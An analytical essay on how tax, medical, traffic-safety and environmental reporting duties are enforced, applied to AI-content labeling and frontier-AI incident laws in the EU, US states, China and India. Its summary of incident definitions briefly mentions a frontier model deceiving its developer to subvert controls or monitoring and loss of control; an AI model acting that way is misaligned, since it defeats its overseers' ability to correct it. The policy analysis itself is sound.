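An audit may make later reporting worse. Beer, Kasper and colleagues' *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (2019) studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans. The year after an audit, reported income was 64 percent higher than it would otherwise have been if the audit had led to additional tax, and about 15 percent lower if it had not.

Some people in the second group may have been hiding income that the examiner missed, and concluded that they could safely hide more. Others may have been too cautious before the audit and learned that they could legally claim more deductions. Reported income alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

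The IRS had also chosen these people for audit because they seemed risky, and the researchers had to construct a comparison group statistically. The British audits were random, and people with correct returns showed no such decline. The 15 percent drop is therefore a warning that audits can have this effect, but weak evidence that they usually do.

In their 2025 article, Beer and colleagues compare audits by mail with audits in person, using data on about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. They matched audited and unaudited people on more than 200 characteristics, including the risk score the IRS uses to select cases. In-person audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next return raised the tax reported over the following two years by an average of 42 percent. Mail audits that began equally early lowered reported tax by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second.

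Yet mail audits that began after the taxpayer had filed the next return raised later reported tax by 26 percent. Differences in the issues audited don't explain this, and the researchers don't know what does. Mail audits in general may have less effect because many people don't realize they were audited. In surveys, most people who have had a mail audit say they have never been audited. Many authors who get a routine email from a journal asking about AI use may likewise not realize that anyone checked.

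Audits look much more profitable when later reporting is counted. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a dollar spent on American audits initially brings in $2.17 on average. It finds that improved reporting by the same taxpayers later brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself, twice the British ratio. Counting this later revenue, an additional dollar spent on auditing yields more than $12 for the top tenth of earners and about $5 for the bottom half.

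These returns show that the IRS could profitably do many more audits, but not that audits can make self-reported income as accurate as reported wages. At an audit rate of 0.3 percent, even a large improvement among audited people barely changes the overall misreporting rate unless audits also deter others from misreporting.

### Larger penalties

In the simplest version of the deterrence model, an authority can make up for rare audits with large fines. With a penalty of 20 percent, doubling the chance of detection from 2 to 4 percent raises the expected payment on $1,000 of evaded tax from $24 to $48. Keeping the chance at 2 percent and raising the penalty to 140 percent also raises it to $48, and costs the authority almost nothing. The larger penalty should deter people who dislike risk even more, because they could lose more.

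Real people don't seem to respond this way. Alm, Jackson and McKee tested the idea in laboratory experiments in 1992, in which participants earned money, chose how much to declare, and faced random audits. Higher audit rates made them declare somewhat more, but higher fines had almost no effect. Because the sums were small, the experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to a fine large enough to ruin them.

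For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues ran a much larger test with real firms in Uruguay. The tax authority sent letters to more than 20,000 firms. Some letters gave the chance of an audit and the typical penalty, calculated from random samples of similar firms. Because the samples differed, similar firms received different figures, all of them truthful. Firms that were told about audits paid more tax than firms whose letters didn't mention them. But firms that saw higher figures did not pay noticeably more than those that saw lower ones. Being reminded of audits seems to have mattered more than the odds or the size of the fine.

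The British results suggest the same, since people caught misreporting reported more accurately afterwards even without a penalty. These results don't isolate the effect of penalties, because HMRC didn't assign them at random and probably reserved them for worse cases. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think that a larger fine can replace a better chance of detection.

Very large fines also have practical problems. At a 0.4 percent detection rate, the simple model requires a penalty of 249 times the evaded tax. Someone who owed £1,000 would be fined £249,000, and most British underpayers owed £1,000 or less. Many of them had presumably made a mistake, and as in Denmark, examiners would often struggle to tell this from fraud. British law caps the penalty at 100 percent of the tax due. American law allows 75 percent for civil fraud, but the IRS has to prove intent with clear and convincing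 evidence.

The economist James Andreoni pointed out in 1991 that judges and juries may also become more reluctant to convict as the punishment grows, so raising a fine can reduce the chance that offenders pay it. Similarly, if a journal punished undeclared AI use with a lifetime ban, its editors might stop reporting doubtful cases.

Penalties are still useful, as the Ecuadorian firms that ignored the tax authority's emails show. A penalty has to be large enough that correcting the declaration is the better choice once someone has noticed the problem. Once penalties are that large, money is probably better spent on detecting more problems.

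### Moral appeals

Letters are the cheapest of the three tools, and tax authorities have tested many versions of them. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) combined the results of dozens of randomized trials in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*. Without a letter, about a quarter of taxpayers complied. A simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral message to the reminder, such as an appeal to fairness or a statement that most people pay, raised compliance by another 1.4 points, while adding a warning about audits or penalties instead raised it by another 3.2 points.

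For every 1,000 people, about 250 would comply anyway and 27 more would respond to a reminder. The moral message would add 14, and the warning would add 32. Roughly 700 would not comply whichever letter they got. The letters may still be worth sending because they cost so little, but their effects tended to fade quickly.

Many of these trials involved people who were late paying a bill. The authority already knew how much they owed, so the letter only had to get them to pay. Persuading people to reveal income the authority doesn't know about is harder, and is closer to persuading them to declare AI use.

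In two experiments in Minnesota in the mid-1990s, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod sent tens of thousands of taxpayers one of two moral appeals before they filed. One explained which public services their taxes paid for, and the other said that most people report honestly. Neither had a clear effect on the income people reported.

The same researchers sent a smaller group letters saying that the state would closely examine their next returns. People with low and middle incomes reported more, especially if they had business income. People with high incomes reported less than similar people who got no letter. The researchers suggest that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation, and so start with a low offer. Frontier developers also have lawyers, and might describe incidents as narrowly as possible if they expected an examination.

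### Signing at the top

For several years, moving the signature on a form from its usual place at the bottom to the top seemed to be a much better way to appeal to honesty. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were more honest when they signed before filling in the answers, supposedly because signing reminded them of their morals before they had a chance to lie.

Their paper described two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurance company. Customers had to report their odometer readings, and a lower reading could mean a cheaper policy. Those who signed first reported driving about 10 percent more. The result was impressive for a change that cost nothing, and several government agencies adopted the idea.

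In 2020 the original researchers and two new colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They ran five related experiments with 4,559 participants in total, then closely repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 participants. Signing first made no difference to honesty in any of the six experiments.

In 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who write the research blog Data Colada, showed with anonymous colleagues that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The distances that customers had supposedly driven were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and stopped abruptly there. In real data, most drivers cluster around a typical distance, and a few drive very far. The journal, *PNAS*, retracted the paper that September.

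There is no longer any good reason to expect a signed promise of honesty at the top of a journal's submission form to help, though adding one would be easy and harmless.

### People who pay when nobody checks

Honesty may still matter even though these appeals failed. A letter can only change how honest someone is, and it may fail because most people decided how honest to be long before it arrived. Economists call the underlying willingness to pay "tax morale", and measuring it requires a tax that people could evade without any risk.

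Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) found one in Bavaria. Protestant parishes there charge their members a small annual tax based on income. Members assess themselves, and the church had never punished anyone for paying too little. The researchers had access to official income records, so unlike the parishes, they knew what each person owed. About 20 percent paid at least the full amount.

A purely selfish person would have paid nothing, so these people had other reasons to comply. The researchers conclude that a sense of duty explains a significant part of their compliance. The result may not carry over exactly to other settings, because the sums were small and the money went to the members' own church, which some may have wanted to support anyway.

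Advani and colleagues see a possible sign of tax morale in who misreports in Britain. Third-party reporting was a good predictor of how much income people left out, but a poor predictor of whether they left out any. Examiners found errors by 28.5 percent of people with wages and only 10.5 percent of people with dividends, even though employers report wages to HMRC. Some British filers evidently misreport a little despite a high chance of detection, while others report accurately when they could get away with reporting less.

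The Bavarian tax is probably a better guide to AI disclosure than the income tax, because most journals neither check AI statements nor punish false ones. Evidence from the Bavarian tax suggests that a minority of authors will still declare all their AI use, but that a journal relying on goodwill alone will miss undeclared use by many of the others.

Dwenger and colleagues also tested whether enforcement would reduce this goodwill. They told some members that the church would check a certain share of payments against the official records. More of those who had been underpaying then paid, and the researchers found no sign that people already paying voluntarily became less willing to pay.

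## What do accident-reporting duties show that tax does not?

Income is easier to check than most things because somebody paid it, the payer often kept a record, and both can state it as an amount of money. An accident may have no outside witness, and the company responsible may not notice it for months, or ever. Even people who agree on what happened can disagree about whether it was serious enough to report.

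Reporting duties also tend to cover only the accidents a company knows about, so a company can report fewer by looking for them less carefully. A salary is harder to leave out this way, because few taxpayers could plausibly claim not to know they had one.

These differences matter more for AI developers than for authors, who usually know whether they used a chatbot. Medicine, aviation, road vehicles and industrial pollution are closer comparisons for developers, because authorities in those fields have long tried to get people to report what went wrong.

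### Drug reactions

Regulators learn about the side effects of medicines largely from doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who usually have little to lose by reporting them because somebody else made the drug. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with reactions that researchers had found in other ways, such as monitoring hospital patients. According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the studies gave 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent.

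That range makes it hard to estimate the true total from the reports. If an agency receives 60 reports about a drug, the median rate implies 1,000 reactions. But the true total could be about 330 if 82 percent of reactions went unreported, or 3,000 if 98 percent did.

Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often, though for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent unreported. A review of hospital practice, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4 percent reached the national reporting program. Higher rates are possible, since an Australian hospital reported 72 percent of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

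People under-report partly because they don't recognize what they are seeing. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of 132 health professionals, 62 percent said they had always reported the reactions they became aware of. But more than half of those had never suspected a reaction, so they had never reported one. Among the 89 people who had noticed at least one, only 44 percent said they always reported.

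Some of those who had never suspected a reaction may have had few patients at risk, and others may have missed the signs. Either way, they could truthfully say they had met their duty. An AI developer that never notices its models misbehaving could say the same.

Drug companies have more to lose than doctors. *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

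### Cruise's incomplete report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The rule, called the Standing General Order, resembles the new duties of AI developers because a company must report on its own product within a few days, often using data that only it holds.

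On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed its report the next day, as the order required, but left the dragging out of its description of the crash. According to NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, the company had given the agency a video of the whole incident earlier that day.

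Cruise's report was on time, so a simple count of reports would have shown full compliance. The video let NHTSA see what the written description left out. Without the video, the agency would have needed another source, such as a witness or the victim.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for improving its reporting. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) adds that the company had to report traffic violations and all software updates for two years, and that a California regulator had fined it $112,500 over the same incident. The victim reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

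Cruise lost much more from the crash than the fines. *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (Chapman, 2024) reports that California revoked Cruise's license for driverless operation, and that the company suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. But California regulators also said the cars were a danger to the public, so these losses weren't only a punishment for misreporting, and a full report might have led to many of them too. Companies in this position therefore have a strong reason to leave things out of their reports, and a $1.5 million fine does little to offset it.

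### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla because the carmaker had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. According to Claims Journal (2025), NHTSA's order generally gave companies one or five days to report a crash, and Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection that it said it had fixed.

The reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident, as it does for AI developers in California, so even these reports may have been on time. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed 123 reports and asked for the date Tesla first received notice of each incident.

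The agency also asked how Tesla finds reportable crashes, how that process had changed since 2021, and when its data systems had been down. These questions concern how well the company looks for crashes. NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company may never have reported. Customers are a useful independent source because they were in the car, but AI developers' internal tests have no comparable outside witnesses.

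In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized the crash data in a letter published by Markey's office (2026). They pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have sent the data, and that this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. If so, the worst crashes may be among the most likely to be missing from Tesla's automatic records. Deaths usually leave other traces, such as police reports, but a company has to look for those.

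The senators also showed how much crash counts depend on definitions. In its public safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash as involving its Full Self-Driving system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver sees trouble and takes control ten seconds before a crash, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not in Tesla's statistics.

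The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. A company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has a tenth of the crash rate of one with 50 crashes in 10 million miles, but both send NHTSA the same number of reports. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, and it can serve that purpose without mileage, but it cannot show which company is safest.

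### The reward for not looking

Suppose a law fines companies $10 million for hiding an incident they know about, and the authorities discover 10 percent of hidden incidents. A company that hides a known incident pays $1 million on average. A company that never noticed the incident pays nothing, even if the authorities discover it. Not noticing an incident therefore saves a company up to $1 million on average, on top of what it saves on monitoring.

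Doubling the fine would double this reward too. A law can avoid the problem by requiring companies to monitor their systems, or by holding them responsible for incidents a careful company would have noticed. Authorities can also check companies' monitoring directly, as NHTSA tried to do with Tesla.

Companies do have their own reasons to look into incidents. A carmaker that doesn't know why its cars crash will struggle to fix them, and it may still have to pay the victims. These reasons are weakest when an incident doesn't make the product noticeably worse and the company owes nobody compensation for it.

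### How much leniency to offer

A lower fine for companies that report themselves can make reporting cheaper than staying silent. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a company will report only if the reduced fine is no higher than what it expects to pay by staying silent, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a $10 million fine, silence costs $1 million on average, so a company that reports itself should pay no more than about $1 million.

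Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have broken a rule, and an agency thoroughly examines 10 percent of companies at random. Without leniency, it conducts 100 examinations, finds about 10 violations and collects $100 million in fines. If it offers a reduced fine of $1 million to companies that report themselves, all 100 violators should come forward and pay the same $100 million in total. The agency must still examine 10 percent of the 900 companies that reported nothing, because otherwise violators could safely stay silent. That takes 90 examinations instead of 100, and the agency learns about all 100 violations instead of about 10.

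A 90 percent discount leaves a company with the same reason to spend on safety, because its expected fine is the same with or without leniency. Even without the discount, violators were paying only $1 million each on average, because most of them never got caught. The authorities can also limit the discount to the fine and leave victims free to claim full compensation.

The objection is stronger when some violations are much easier to discover than others. A company whose victim has already complained may face an 80 percent chance of detection and so expect to pay $8 million. A flat offer of $1 million would save it $7 million. A company with a 2 percent chance of detection expects to pay only $200,000, so it would ignore the same offer. A flat discount therefore rewards companies whose violations were likely to come out anyway and fails to bring in those with the best-hidden violations.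 Kaplow and Shavell recommend a smaller reduction once the authorities have substantial evidence, which would at least solve the first problem.

A company also stands to lose more than the fine. Suppose publicity about an incident would cost it another $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers. With a 10 percent chance of detection, staying silent has an expected cost of 10 percent of $13 million, or $1.3 million. Reporting costs at least $3 million if the report becomes public, so the company would stay silent even if the agency waived the whole fine. Keeping reports confidential could remove much of this extra cost. If reports are public, a full waiver could work only if the chance of detection exceeded 23 percent.

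Leniency fails when the chance of detection is close to zero. If that chance is 0.1 percent, staying silent about a harm costs $10,000 on average, so the agency would have to reduce the $10 million fine to $10,000 for those who report. The agency might then get reports, but such a small fine would hardly deter anyone from causing the harm. An incident that stays inside an AI company may well be this hard to discover.

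### Pilots and polluters

American aviation authorities offer pilots leniency in a way that avoids some of these problems. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details before sharing the information. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The FAA may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

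The offer of leniency excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and also pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. These exclusions largely answer the complaint that leniency excuses harm, because the system mainly collects near misses and small errors. NASA also has no power to punish pilots, which makes its promise of confidentiality easier to believe. But the reports are voluntary, so counting them doesn't show how often pilots make a given mistake.

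Leniency for companies has a more mixed record. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) audit policy, companies that promptly disclose and correct violations can avoid the punitive part of a fine, though the EPA can still recover what they gained by breaking the rules. Companies get the full reduction only if they found the violation through a systematic check, which gives them a reason to run such checks.

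Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from companies that reported themselves, which seems to have been justified on average. But an earlier version of the study found these improvements only at facilities with good past records, and not at those with more problematic histories, where a regulator would most want to see them.

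The companies in these studies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been about to improve anyway. The results therefore support using self-reports as a sign of good management, but they don't prove that reporting makes companies improve.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the EPA policy between 1998 and 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught breaking the rules. Large companies used the policy more than small ones. Disclosures tended to involve paperwork violations, such as missing reports, rather than more serious violations of emission limits or permits. An agency could receive many honest disclosures of this kind and still know little about the worst pollution.

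The same study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose. This seems to contradict Kaplow and Shavell, whose argument depends on the fear of detection. It also conflicts with other work by Short and Toffel, who found that regulators must put substantial resources into enforcement to get companies to participate. Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison group, which consisted entirely of companies that regulators had caught. Those companies had probably been inspected more often than a typical company, which would hide some of the effect of inspections on disclosure.

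### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Detection depends on examiners who report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay these auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

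Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

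In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy as measured by these "back-checks". The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

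Late in the second year, the colleges checked plants in both systems. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had been misreporting:

| Share of readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | Plants hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7 percent of plants above the particle limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. The auditors seem to have favored numbers just under the limit because these were legal without looking suspiciously good. Some overstated the pollution from very clean plants, presumably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring.

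Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

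About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in under 10 percent of cases where inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 percent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. More accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a good reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had much less to fear.

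More inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funder, describes a parallel trial in which retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. Plants received more citations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that there were still too many steps between an inspection and the threat of punishment.

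The researchers introduced the new audit rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons give some evidence, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Back-checks may also have helped, since auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants that still hired them directly.

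The parts probably need each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will get more business, however well the central fund pays. Random assignment removes that advantage, but a plant can still bribe the auditor if nobody checks the readings.

The new system did little to get more plants to file audit reports. Each year about 30 percent of the plants in it filed none, much as in the old system, and Duflo and colleagues saw signs that especially dirty plants were less likely to file. Better auditors help only if the dirtiest plants can't avoid being audited. Similarly, an auditor can check a report of an AI incident only if the developer has filed one.

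Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in January 2015. But 3ie, which funded the experiment, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks four years later. Officials read the auditors' reports instead, and invented numbers are much harder to catch that way than by measuring the pollution again.

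## What do AI disclosure laws require, and what does silence cost?

Laws on AI-generated content can put the duty to disclose on the company that makes the AI tool, the person who publishes the output, or the platform that carries it. Laws on AI incidents put the duty almost entirely on the company behind the model or system. A tool maker or platform can report what a user did as a third party, as an employer reports an employee's wages. When a developer reports on its own model, there is usually no third party to do the same.

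### Who has to disclose AI-generated content

| Law | Tool maker | Person who publishes | Platform | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable mark in the output | Label deepfakes and some texts | Nothing under this article | August 2, 2026 (older tools: December 2) |
| China's labeling measures | Hidden mark, often a visible label too | Declare AI content when posting | Check for marks and add labels | September 1, 2025 |
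| India's 2026 amendment to its IT rules | Label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Declare AI content on large platforms | Verify the declaration and add labels | February 20, 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden mark, optional visible label, free detection tool | Nothing | Show users the provenance data | August 2, 2026 (platforms: January 1, 2027) |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Tell users about the AI and label its output | Nothing | Nothing | January 22, 2026 |

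The European marking duty has only just come fully into force. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that tools that went on the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from that day, while older ones had until December 2. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older tools the four extra months when it amended the AI Act in July.

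In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Tool makers who follow it are generally expected to combine several kinds of machine-readable mark, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). But under the Omnibus, such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows the code can still break the law.

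Marking by the tool maker resembles withholding because it happens before the user receives the file and doesn't depend on the user's honesty. It is also fairly easy to check. An inspector can generate a hundred images with a public tool and see whether they carry the mark. This kind of test can't show whether a particular user removed a mark or used an unmarked tool.

The European duty on publishers is narrower. They must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) mentions an exemption for material that has been through human review or editorial control. For text, the AI Act grants this exemption only if a person or company also holds editorial responsibility. A news site must label an AI-written article about an election if it publishes the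 text without review, but not if an editor reviewed it and the publisher holds editorial responsibility for it.

An unlabeled article could thus have been written by a human, written by AI and then reviewed, or published in violation of the law, and readers can't tell which. Most papers in medical journals would probably qualify for the exemption because editors review them, so authors' duty to declare AI use still comes mainly from the journals' own rules.

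China's measures rely on both users' declarations and tool makers' records. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden mark in the file, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no mark but the user declares AI use, and as suspected if there is neither but it detects signs of AI. Users can ask a tool maker for output without a visible label, but the tool maker must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months, which is the closest any of these laws comes to the reporting that employers do for wages.

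In India, platforms with more than five million registered users must ask users whether their posts contain AI-generated material and use technical tools to check the answers. A platform that knowingly lets unlabeled material through can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to doubt their users, and may label some genuine photographs as AI-made because a wrong label harms them much less than losing immunity.

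The Californian and South Korean laws place no requirements on ordinary users. California's law covers only tools with more than a million monthly users, and only images, video and audio, so it would not help a journal check a manuscript. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and its government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

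California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The definition, as it stands in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
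2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property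 damage.

The first three categories all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under the first category. The same would be true if a model escaped its developer's control for a week and destroyed $10 million worth of data. Officials would probably learn more about future danger from either event than from many accidents that injure someone.

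The fourth category can apply even when no harm occurs, but it is very open to interpretation. The New York act doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and a developer has to judge for itself whether an event demonstrated a materially increased risk. This is partly why it was unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the definition to meet opponents' objections, limiting certain categories to events that actually result in harm. They also dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

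The duty covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. California encourages but doesn't require reports about models trained with less computation, however capable they are.

Fewer companies face penalties than have a duty to report incidents. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's clause has the same limit. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report its incidents, but neither clause provides a fine if it doesn't.

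### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force among the three states. New York's final version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but its audit duty and its requirement to publish a safety framework begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

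California gives developers 15 days to file an ordinary incident report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states allow only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger seems meant to stop a company from delaying the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

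New York developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Illinois developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). New York's reports, like California's, are exempt from public-records requests.

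The public will see only summaries of the incidents, which must be anonymized and aggregated. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. CalMatters, a Californian news organization, notes that readers therefore won't learn which models caused the incidents, and that even the versions legislators receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

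Reports from the public could give the states some third-party information, but officials don't have to review them. Under SB 53's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. New York's act makes the same distinction.

Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Cal OES accepts these summaries confidentially through the same portal as incident reports. Unlike with incident reports, officials know when to expect a summary, so a missing one is noticeable. California weakens this advantage by letting the developer specify another reasonable schedule. In New York, the office has to agree to a different schedule.

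New York will also have a record of who should be filing. From 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts and must be renewed every two years. The developers must share the cost of running the office, which is one way to fund enforcement. Illinois has similar provisions, according to the Daily Herald. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the report on which SB 53 is based, told CalMatters that SB 53's effect depends heavily on the resources of the agencies enforcing it.

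### Europe's incident duties

The AI Act has separate incident rules for models and for finished products. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition also requires actual harm, but much less than the American threshold of $1 billion. A separate voluntary code for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths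 and 15 for most other harm. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, even when nobody was injured.

Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. But this duty covers practically no systems until the rules that determine which ones are high-risk take effect. The Omnibus postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

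The AI Office itself will receive these reports for chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus also gave it powers over these systems. Its inspectors can enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and it can order a company to preserve data and explain how its systems work. These powers also apply to the marking duty.

### The laws compared with income tax

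| Law | Third-party information | Audit power | Maximum penalty | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI-generated content | Tool maker's mark | Authorities can inspect offices and records | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Self-reporting counts when setting the fine |
| China, content | Tool maker's mark, platform's check, some user logs | Under existing internet laws | Set by other laws | No fixed discount |
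| India, content | Platform's check | None specific to labeling | Platform's loss of immunity | No fixed discount |
| California, content | Tool maker's mark | None specific to labeling | $5,000 per violation per day | No fixed discount |
| South Korea, content | Tool maker's label | Ministry can investigate | 30 million won | No fixed discount |
| California, incidents | Reports from the public and employees | No required audit | $1 million per violation | No fixed discount |
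| New York, incidents | Reports from the public | No required audit | $1 million, then $3 million | No fixed discount |
| Illinois, incidents | Reports from the public | Annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No fixed discount |
| EU, general-purpose models | Complaints from firms that build on the model | Commission can demand documents and test models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No fixed discount |

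The content laws provide more third-party information than the incident laws because tool makers mark every file their tools produce. The incident laws create no comparable record.

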